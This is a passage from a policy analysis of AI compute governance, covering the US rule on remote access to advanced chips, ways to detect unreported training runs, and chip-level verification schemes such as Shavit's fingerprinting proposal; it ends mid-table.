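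BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that exemption by regulating the chips. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant amount of compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

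**Threshold.** Compute is "significant" above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. This measures capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, though it can perform only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. If it instead rents 700 for two years, it can perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without having "significant" compute.

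**Linked data centres.** Morrison Foerster say the rule adds together data centres whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across them. If a Chinese customer has 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand on such a network, the operator needs a licence. The law firm expects companies to comment on how this works, because many operators link their sites for ordinary reasons and may have to separate the part that serves Chinese customers.

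Under US export law, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true. Officials can infer this awareness from a deliberate failure to look, so a server maker can't protect itself by never asking who a data centre's tenants are. The rule directs data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly.

The duty continues after delivery. An operator that lawfully acquired its chips, even second-hand, still needs a licence to increase a Chinese customer's access from 500 H100s to 900. The duty also applies if the American chips are in a foreign-made server.

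**Existing services.** A data centre that already provided this much compute to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what a customer sees. But a Chinese social media company could train a language model on the same chips that rank its videos, and the provider's bill would look the same either way. To rely on the exemption safely, the provider has to find out what the chips are being used for, which takes more than identifying the customer.

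A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion to China likely. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US-based companies are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed.

The government issued all this without first asking for comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that an "interim final" rule can skip the usual notice period. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen that happen.

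### Objections to the rule

Before the rule came out, the technology site Gear Live objected on legal grounds that BIS regulates the movement of goods and that "a remote login is not a shipment". BIS can answer this objection when someone ships new chips to a data centre. Its legal case is weaker when an operator gives a Chinese customer more time on chips the operator has owned for years, because no goods move. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about past remote access contestable.

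Congress could settle this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had still not voted on its version that summer.

Another objection is lost business. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a news site's summary of a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The firm also reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that banks had put related loans on hold. These figures are recent and come from one firm. They also combine the effects of the access rule and the new licences for the five countries, and some delayed business may go ahead once BIS grants licences.

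SemiAnalysis supports some restrictions, but a few days before the rule, its article *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) warned that badly designed limits on remote access would damage American interests and that politicians were not thinking the consequences through. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States enforces the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

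Supporters reply that export controls make little sense if a buyer can rent the chips it is barred from buying. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Michael Lawler, the Republican who introduced the House bill, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. This is a good argument for treating rented and purchased chips alike, but how much compute the rule will deny to Chinese companies depends on whether BIS can enforce it.

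### Doubts about enforcement

The case of Megaspeed, a provider based in Singapore, gives some reason to doubt that governments would act quickly on such reports. The company rents compute in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police the following month. ABC News reports that in November 2026 the Treasury Secretary was still criticising the department for restricting sales to Megaspeed too late, even though the investigation concerned a single large provider and Nvidia had complete records of its sales.

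If the suspicions are right, the case also shows a weakness in using providers as intermediaries. The government relies on providers to report their customers honestly, and a provider that is moving chips illegally won't do that.

BIS has limited power over a foreign data centre that already has its chips. Its main threat is to cut off future supplies, which matters mainly to operators that plan to expand. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and stricter chip licensing. Some governments may cooperate. Malaysia, for example, has advised its data centres not to host or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Such advice doesn't help an operator recognise a new shell company that isn't yet on a list.

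The ownership test also has a gap. A start-up with Chinese founders, investors and customers can put its headquarters in Singapore and have no Chinese parent company. The provider is supposed to check who owns it, but the start-up may not need a licence unless it is renting the chips on behalf of someone in China.

Remote access is also only one way to use restricted chips from China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in the country. That would be about 1.2 million H100s, based on the power that Sastry and colleagues give for H100 servers. The number is within Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled by the end of 2025 but well above its middle estimate. A rule on renting does not affect chips already in China, though the licences for the five countries may slow the arrival of more.

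It will be hard to tell how well the rule works. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion and did not explain how it would measure success. A fall in Chinese rentals could mean that the rule is working or that customers have become better at hiding.

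### Denying compute and overseeing safety

The rule is meant to keep a rival from using American technology. BIS lists the military and intelligence uses it fears, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, and asks providers where a customer's ultimate parent is based. It doesn't ask what the customer is training or how it tests and protects its models. A provider needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company that wants to design medicines, but the rule will not require anyone to tell the government if an American, French or Indian company rents 100,000 for a dangerous experiment.

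The two aims can conflict, because denying compute may slow training runs but makes the remaining ones harder to see. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and using overseas data centres only for inference. Overseas providers, some of which answer to governments friendly to the United States, would then have no records of those training runs.

A safety regulator could still reuse much of BIS's procedure. The reporting scheme above would also need to trace customers' ultimate parent companies, add up linked data centres and check again when a customer expands. The regulator would have to apply these procedures to every large customer regardless of nationality, count chip-hours instead of capacity, and require a report instead of a licence.

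### Developers that own their chips

A provider's report is most useful when the provider is independent of the developer, but many of the largest developers rely mainly on their own or their parent companies' chips, so the provider's report and the developer's would come from the same company. Epoch AI estimates that three such developers, Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI, accounted for about half of the compute that the five leading developers used in December 2025.

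Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover AI companies that run their own data centres too, so that a company can't escape by describing its use as internal or by not calling itself a customer. The resulting record would not be independent, because the company would be reporting on itself. It might still help if the head of the data centres and the head of the laboratory had to sign it separately, because a false declaration would then involve more people, any of whom could inform the regulator. For independent evidence, the regulator needs a source outside the company, such as an inspector, the chip supplier or the electricity company.

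OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips from providers that are not neutral. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it. Google already knows how many chips Anthropic uses because it bills Anthropic for them, so it would learn nothing new by reporting the total. But requiring Google to verify what the chips are doing would give it a reason to study a rival's work. A provider should therefore have to report only the identity and chip-hours of customers it competes with, and a regulator or an independent auditor should make any closer check.

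Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, because it covers only customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more and the few providers with large AI clusters.

### Privacy and the cost to small providers

If the law requires providers to identify every customer, a student who rents one chip for an afternoon has to hand over identity documents, and the provider has to store them safely. This intrudes on the student's privacy with almost no benefit, since the student can't train anything near the threshold. The law could instead require full identification only from customers that use more than 1% of the threshold in a year. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 830,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $700,000 on Heim and Koessler's estimate of training costs. Suppliers in most industries would want to know the identity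 of a customer who spends that much.

Someone could open a hundred small accounts to stay below the reporting threshold, so providers would still have to look for accounts that share a payment card or are used for the same task. This is less intrusive than collecting passports, and most providers already do something similar to stop fraud.

For large customers, the concern is mostly commercial secrecy. Heim and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals much more strongly than companies. Competitors would learn from a leaked monthly total when a laboratory had started a big run. Providers should therefore send the regulator only totals above the alert level and keep the details themselves.

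Foreign customers may object more strongly. A European ministry may not want its American cloud provider reporting on it to Washington. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, and could push AI developers towards countries with weaker rules. They propose that governments jointly adopt similar duties, but don't work out how the different legal systems would fit together.

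Small providers can mostly stay outside a safety scheme. A provider with fewer than about 2,400 H100s can't supply any customer with a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year at 34% utilisation, even if it rents that customer every chip. It could just declare its size each year and notify the regulator if it grows, though a lower alert level would require a lower size limit for this exemption.

The November rule applies to much smaller companies, because its threshold is about 760 H100s. An operator with 1,000 can avoid needing a licence by limiting customers from China and the other listed countries to 750 chips in total, but it still has to find out who owns each of its larger customers. A company like Microsoft has a department for this, while a small operator may have to hire a law firm for every doubtful case or turn the customer away.

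## Finding large training runs that were not reported

If neither a developer nor its compute provider reports a training run, a regulator has to find it some other way. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own compute figures. None of them had an independent technical way to confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

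Large training runs leave traces because they need many chips and a lot of power. At 34% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s. The chips would cost about $1.3 billion at their 2022 price, and their servers would draw about 49 MW. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period needs a tenth as much, or about $130 million of chips and 5 MW. An investigator would do best to start with records that cover many companies, then narrow the search to a site, a customer and finally the people involved.

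| Evidence | What it shows | Main source of error | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | How many chips a company bought | Resale, and chips that never go on sale | Chip designers, server makers, customs agencies |
| Electricity and permit data | How large a site is and how much power it uses | Other kinds of computing use power too | Utilities, grid operators, local authorities |
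| Satellite and thermal images | Where large sites are and whether they are running | Small sites and rough power estimates | Satellite companies, governments, Epoch AI |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | No information about its use | No regulator yet |
| Provider metadata | Who used which chips, and for how long | Each provider knows only its own customers | Compute providers |
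| Whistleblowers | What a run was for and who knew about it | One person's partial knowledge | Staff of developers and their suppliers |

### Chip sales and a chip registry

Sellers keep records of who bought their chips, as Nvidia did in the Megaspeed case. An official can compare these records with the clusters that companies have declared. Suppose a company has bought 60,000 H100s and declared one cluster of 20,000. The other 40,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the official should ask where they are. The company may have an innocent answer, such as that it uses them to run a chatbot or has sold them.

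Sales records go out of date when the first buyer resells the chips. A chip registry would fix this by listing each chip's owner and location and requiring an update whenever either changes. Companies such as Google and Amazon, which design chips and install them in their own data centres without selling them, would have to register each chip on installation.

A registry would have to be very accurate to rule out a hidden run. If it covered the world's 15 million H100-equivalents but 1% went missing from its records, those 150,000 would be enough for almost four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. A registry would be more useful for finding companies whose figures are inconsistent. Epoch AI's sales estimates can be off by a factor of 1.5, which makes them too rough even for that.

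Among recent American bills, the closest to a registry is a version of the Chip Security Act that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current user of each exported AI chip. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips.

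The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States, where about 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up. That exclusion makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a safety regulator relying on the amendment would miss most of the chips, including those that American developers use domestically.

### Electricity and permits

Utilities meter large sites to bill them, and grid operators learn about new ones when a builder asks for a connection. Local authorities receive applications for buildings and backup generators. Permits are the earliest evidence of a new site, but they may name a property company instead of the AI developer that will use the chips.

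The US government has no complete national record of data centres' power use. On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, published a Federal Register notice proposing an annual survey to fill this gap. The survey, Form EIA-872, would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, taking 12,200 hours in total and costing respondents about $1.16 million. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the agency plans to run the survey later that year.

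The agency first tested the idea with voluntary pilot studies, which EIA (2026) announced in March 2026, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in support of a mandatory survey, and EIA (2026) replied in April that the approval for its pilots required answers to be voluntary. The November notice does not settle whether companies will have to answer the national survey.

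The 1 MW threshold is low enough to be useful. One megawatt can run about 780 H100s, almost the same number as the threshold in the November rule on remote access. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

However, an investigator needs the name of a site, and the agency would publish only totals. A 2018 confidentiality law reserves companies' answers for statistical purposes, so an AI regulator could not use one company's form to open a case. The data would also arrive late, because each survey asks about the previous year. A run in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 survey. Totals could still help the regulator judge how much it is missing. If data centres in one region used far more power than the declared clusters and known cloud services there could account for, the regulator would know to search that region.

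Grid operators' records are better suited to finding particular sites. In July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, proposed a registry of large electricity users (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). PJM wants to be able to cut these users' power during shortages. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement for utilities to report users of 50 MW or more to such a registry. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the Energy Information Administration to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey.

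The 50 MW threshold happens to be close to the power that a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs on H100s, which is 49 MW for servers plus cooling. It is about ten times too high to catch runs at the EU's compute threshold, and it will catch fewer runs over time because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same power.

Power use gives only a rough idea of compute. If a site's H100 servers draw 50 MW for 90 days, they perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 60%. The site may not be doing AI work, since climate simulations, chemistry and financial modelling can also use thousands of processors. Ansari found no published estimate of how often regulators monitoring power use would mistake other work for training, and argues that they need one before basing decisions on such monitoring.

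Smaller runs are hard to detect. BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is less than a sixth of the EIA's proposed threshold.

### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI's tracking of data centres shows that outsiders can estimate a site's power from satellite images and permits. The estimates often rely on visible cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the site has to remove. A site's cooling capacity therefore limits how many chips it can run.

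Some of these estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4. For a site with an estimated 100 MW of computing equipment, an error that large could mean that it holds 110,000 H100s instead of 78,000. The estimates are accurate enough for an official to decide that an undeclared site deserves a visit, but too rough to check a developer's FLOP count.

Images of cooling equipment indicate how much computing a site could support, even if its halls are still empty. Thermal images can help show whether the site is running, because a working data centre gives off heat. Ansari lists infrared imaging as a way to detect undeclared data centres. Neither kind of image shows what the chips are being used for.

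A site just below 100 MW, roughly the smallest size Epoch AI looks for, could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is twice California's threshold and twenty times the EU's. Governments have more analysts and better images, so they could search for smaller sites. But a 5 MW data centre, enough for a run at the EU threshold, is one of many similar buildings. At that size, images are more useful for checking a site already identified from another record than for searching a whole country.

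### Chip location checks

A location check estimates roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 3 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is no more than about 300 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, that result would rule out mainland China but would not distinguish Singapore from nearby parts of Malaysia. A slow connection makes a chip look farther away than it is, so correctly located chips will sometimes fail the check.

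Congress is close to requiring some form of check for exported chips. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and a House committee later approved it 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described this move as an escalation of the technology rivalry with China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

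The Chip Security Act was still not law on 9 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it and the two other chip bills are included in the negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. The defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

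The June version shows what such a law might require, though negotiators may have changed it since. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to study the options and a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department could choose among these mechanisms, and could vary them by region and company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
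- location checks by a trusted server, like the one described above.

The department could also accept another method if it gave "significant confidence" that nobody had diverted the chips. The U.S. House text does not direct the department to require hardware changes or a "kill switch" that could disable a chip. It would let the department require reports when a check fails, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs.

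These options differ widely in strength. A statement from the company that controls the chips is also self-reporting, so it has the same weakness as a developer's declaration. An audit is independent, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits under the bill need only be "periodic". Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, wants them to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, and considers the deadlines too long. The point about timing is sound, and the department could address it through its own rules without changing the law.

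The chip industry's public and private statements differ on whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia knows its own chips better than the association does.

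Even a perfect location check would not find an unreported training run. It could show that 40,000 chips were still in the Malaysian data centre that bought them, but the regulator would have to ask the operator who was using them.

### Provider metadata and workload classification

An investigator would turn next to the compute provider's records. Besides chip-hours, Ansari lists data on the network connections between a customer's chips, the chips' power draw and their data traffic. Providers already collect this information for billing, service improvement and fraud detection. If the law required providers to report large-scale use, the regulator would already have the main totals, and an investigator could request the other records for a particular customer.

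These records are also the raw material for workload classification, which works because training and inference make different demands on a cluster.

| Signal | Typical training run | Typical inference | Other computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | High and sustained for weeks | Varies with demand from users | Varies widely |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy and regular, as chips share results | Usually lighter | Heavy in some simulations |
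| Traffic with the internet | Low once the data is on site | Constant, as questions and answers pass through | Depends on the task |
| Use of the chip's cores and memory | Repeats in a regular cycle | Changes with the number and length of requests | Varies widely |
| Share of multiply-and-add operations | High | High | Often lower |

No single signal is enough to identify a training run. The share of multiply-and-add operations, which Ansari takes from a RAND study, helps separate AI from ordinary computing, but training and inference both consist mostly of these operations. Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to identify as training because the model generates attempts at tasks as part of the process, and this looks like inference.

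Researchers have used machine-learning classifiers that combine such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They used datasets such as the one from MIT's Supercloud, a university computing cluster. Ansari considers the method ready for use with cooperative customers.

The 95% figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work on customers who don't cooperate. The people using a university cluster had no reason to mislead a classifier, but a company that has broken the law by not declaring a run does. Ansari found no systematic test of the method against deliberate evasion. The result also comes from research jobs, which are much smaller than the training runs of leading developers. A regulator should treat 95% as closer to the best case than to the accuracy it can expect in an investigation.

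### Why most alarms would be false

When reportable training runs are rare, most of the alarms from a classifier that is 95% accurate can be false. Suppose providers host 1,000 large workloads, of which 20 are training runs that the law requires someone to report. If the classifier misses 5% of the reportable runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other workloads, it will flag 19 reportable runs and 49 workloads that nobody had to report.

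| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable runs | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other workloads | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The classifier finds 19 of the 20 runs, but 49 of its 68 alarms, or 72%, are false. If officials cut off every flagged customer, they would punish more than two innocent customers for each one that had failed to report. Overall accuracy is also misleading here, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 98% of the workloads correctly without finding any of the runs.

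A better classifier would reduce false alarms, but filtering workloads by chip-hours first can reduce them more. If the classifier's error rate fell to 1% each way, about a third of its alarms would still be false. Suppose instead that billing records show that only 120 of the 1,000 workloads, including all 20 reportable runs, used enough chip-hours to reach the threshold. The original classifier, run only on those 120, would raise 24 alarms, 19 of them correct. The provider can apply this filter without new technology.

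An alarm therefore justifies an inquiry but not a penalty. The official can check the customer against existing declarations, ask what it used the chips for, and seek stronger evidence if the answer doesn't fit the records. In some cases this might include a technical proof of what the chips computed. After a false alarm, an honest customer then only has to answer a letter and do a few hours of work, though there will be more letters if providers run the classifier every month.

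### Whistleblowers

A large training run needs researchers, engineers and finance staff, and some of them will know whether the company declared it. They can supply facts that meters and satellite images cannot show, such as the purpose of the run, who decided not to report it and where the records are. The European Commission's AI Office already has a confidential channel for reports from staff.

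A regulator can't rely on whistleblowers, because nobody has to come forward and those who do may not have all the facts. An engineer might see 40,000 chips at work and not know that the company's lawyers had already notified the regulator, or might mistake a set of separate experiments for one run. A whistleblower's report is most useful if it gives details such as the site, dates and number of chips, which officials can check against sales records, power use and the provider's bills.

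### When training takes place at several sites

Developers can also spread training over several smaller sites, and Ansari reports that workload classification becomes less accurate when a workload is spread across providers. Governments could respond in four ways, which work best together.

Regulators could require smaller data centres to register. The EIA's figures suggest that the paperwork would be manageable, since a threshold of 1 MW would produce about 1,400 filings a year, each taking under nine hours. A safety registry would need a shorter form that asked who operated the site, how many AI chips it held and who used most of them. Many of these sites will have few AI chips or none, and their operators could report that in one line. Unlike the energy survey, the registry would need a legal basis for sharing individual answers with investigators.

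Chip tracking would help because it follows chips from one building to another. If a registry recorded the owner and main user of each batch, officials could add up all the chips one company controlled, however many sites it used. The registry would have to cover chips at home as well as abroad, which the American bill would not do. The registry would not need to list every chip. Recording only batches of 100 or more would leave out most small buyers, while the 3,800 H100s needed for a 90-day run at the EU threshold would still make up 38 batches of 100.

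Financial records also cover spending across all of a company's sites. A developer that buys 38,000 H100s spends about $1.3 billion, wherever it puts them, and Heim and Koessler estimate that renting enough compute for the same run costs about $70 million. Auditors, lenders and tax authorities may already have evidence of such spending. A regulator could require large AI developers to report their total compute spending each year, signed by an auditor, and could then check it against the runs they declared. Spending beyond the declared runs would often have an ordinary explanation, since most of a developer's compute goes to experiments and users. Annual accounts also arrive months after a run has ended, so they are more useful for finding past breaches than for stopping current ones.

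The fourth response is to protect whistleblowers. The staff who plan a run know it is a single project even if the chips are in many places, so spreading out a run weakens their testimony less than it weakens other evidence. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who only maintains the cluster.

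Whistleblower protection also depends on what the law requires developers to declare. In the EU, an employee who reveals an undeclared run above 10²⁵ FLOP may be reporting a breach. California does not require developers to announce training runs, so an employee there may have no breach to report. A law meant to encourage staff to speak up should therefore create a clear duty to declare runs, protect anyone with direct knowledge of them, including contractors and data centre staff, and let them go to the regulator without telling their employer first.

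## Verifying what a cluster was used for

An inspector who has found a cluster still has to establish what its chips computed. The invented company Larkfield AI, for example, declared that 40,000 chips spent 83 days pre-training one model. The building, the electricity bill and the provider's invoice would look much the same if 2,000 of those chips had been training something else. An inspector could find out by reading Larkfield's code, data and model weights, but these are the company's most valuable secrets, and a government would be even less willing to show its own to a rival state. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confirm a declaration without revealing the code, data or weights.

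*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. An inspector has to confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters exist. Sales records, power data and satellite images help with the last check, and the methods below deal with the other three. The whole system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator needs to get past only one of them.

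### Shavit's scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a verification design that covers the process from the chip factory to the inspection. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The design assumes a registry that lists who owns each chip.

1. **The chip saves fingerprints.** During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) pauses the work, copies that piece to the developer's storage and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short code that anyone with the same data can recompute, but that nobody can turn back into the data. The moments have to be random, or the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
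2. **The developer keeps a record of the training.** It contains the code and settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The inspector receives only hashes of these.
3. **The inspector examines a random sample of chips**, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. For each one, the inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
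4. **The developer accounts for every hash.** It has to name the training record that produced those weights.
5. **A trusted cluster reruns parts of the training.** This is a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The cluster starts from the earlier one, processes the recorded data and compares the result with the later one. It reports only whether they match.
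6. **The same cluster tests the rule itself**, such as a limit on total compute, a ban on certain training data or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities.

The hash makes the record hard to fake because a piece of a model's weights contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on everything the model has processed so far. A different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same piece. If the developer refuses to explain a hash, the inspector can treat the refusal as evidence of a violation, as a financial auditor would.

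### How many chips to inspect

An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip, because a large training run leaves fingerprints on many of them and one is enough. If a developer has C chips and uses m of them for a forbidden run, the chance of catching it with n random inspections is

1 − (1 − q × m/C)ⁿ

where q is the chance that a chip used in the run has saved at least one fingerprint. With one every ten days on average, q is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, after 30 days.

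Suppose Larkfield used 2,000 of its 40,000 chips for a secret run and an inspector arrived after 30 days. Each inspected chip would have a 5% × 95% = 4.75% chance of exposing the run, so inspecting 48 chips would give a 90% chance of exposing it. If the secret run used only 200 chips, the inspector would need to check about 480 for the same chance.

The number of inspections needed to catch a run depends on the share of the developer's chips it uses, and hardly at all on how many chips the developer owns. Catching a run that uses 1% of the chips takes about 240 inspections, whether the developer owns a thousand chips or a million. The table gives Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. He assumes that the run lasts a year and that H100s work at full speed.

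| Size of run | H100s needed | Inspections a year among 1,000 chips | Among 100,000 | Among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Too few chips for the run | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

For a run close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, an owner of 100,000 chips would face 771 inspections a year. This figure cautiously assumes that the chips run at full speed. At 34% utilisation, the run would need about 920 chips, and about 260 inspections a year would be enough.

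A fingerprint taken before a run crosses the threshold doesn't show that the run crossed it, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the size in the table. An inspector who wants to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP has to plan for runs of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which doubles the number of inspections.

Changing how many chips a training run uses, and for how long, does little to help developers avoid detection. If they use fewer chips for longer, each month's inspections are less likely to find one of those chips, but there are more months of inspections. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even for a run a hundred times as long. Using more chips for less time raises the chance.

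Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, perhaps because their government told them to. Inspectors would then have to treat all the world's chips as one pool. For a stock equal to 30 million H100s, Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. About 310 would be needed for the 40 million H100-equivalents implied by Epoch AI's growth rate for January 2027.

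These figures apply only to chips that save fingerprints. Chips without the necessary security features cannot be monitored this way, and many may be impossible to upgrade. Shavit also found no simple way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise notes that a developer could train models and test new algorithms in a secret data centre without leaving any trace on a monitored chip.

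### Whether a developer could forge the record

The step that reruns training is the least certain part of the scheme. It builds on "proof-of-learning", a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for showing who had trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to fool it. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, because the developer can work from the true record and might use more compute on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem.

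He suggests some defences. The developer has to commit to its record before it learns which tests the inspector will run, so inspectors can keep their tests secret. A rule that every run must start from verifiably random weights would stop a developer from declaring one long run as several short ones. Developers could also register a hash of their training data before they begin, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will save. That defence fails for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

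Even an honest rerun on the same data won't exactly match the original training run, because small rounding differences between chips accumulate. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed, and instead compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, within a measured tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses secure hardware to rerun a few of the network's layers for a few training steps. The hardware checks the hashes of the inputs and reports a failure if the results differ by more than a set amount.

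A tolerance wide enough to allow for normal variation in honest results can also let some forged results pass. The tolerance needed may shrink as calculations become more repeatable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, report that inference is already exactly repeatable on many systems if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. They also report that DeepSeek has published software that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable with little apparent loss of speed.

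### What other methods can prove

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
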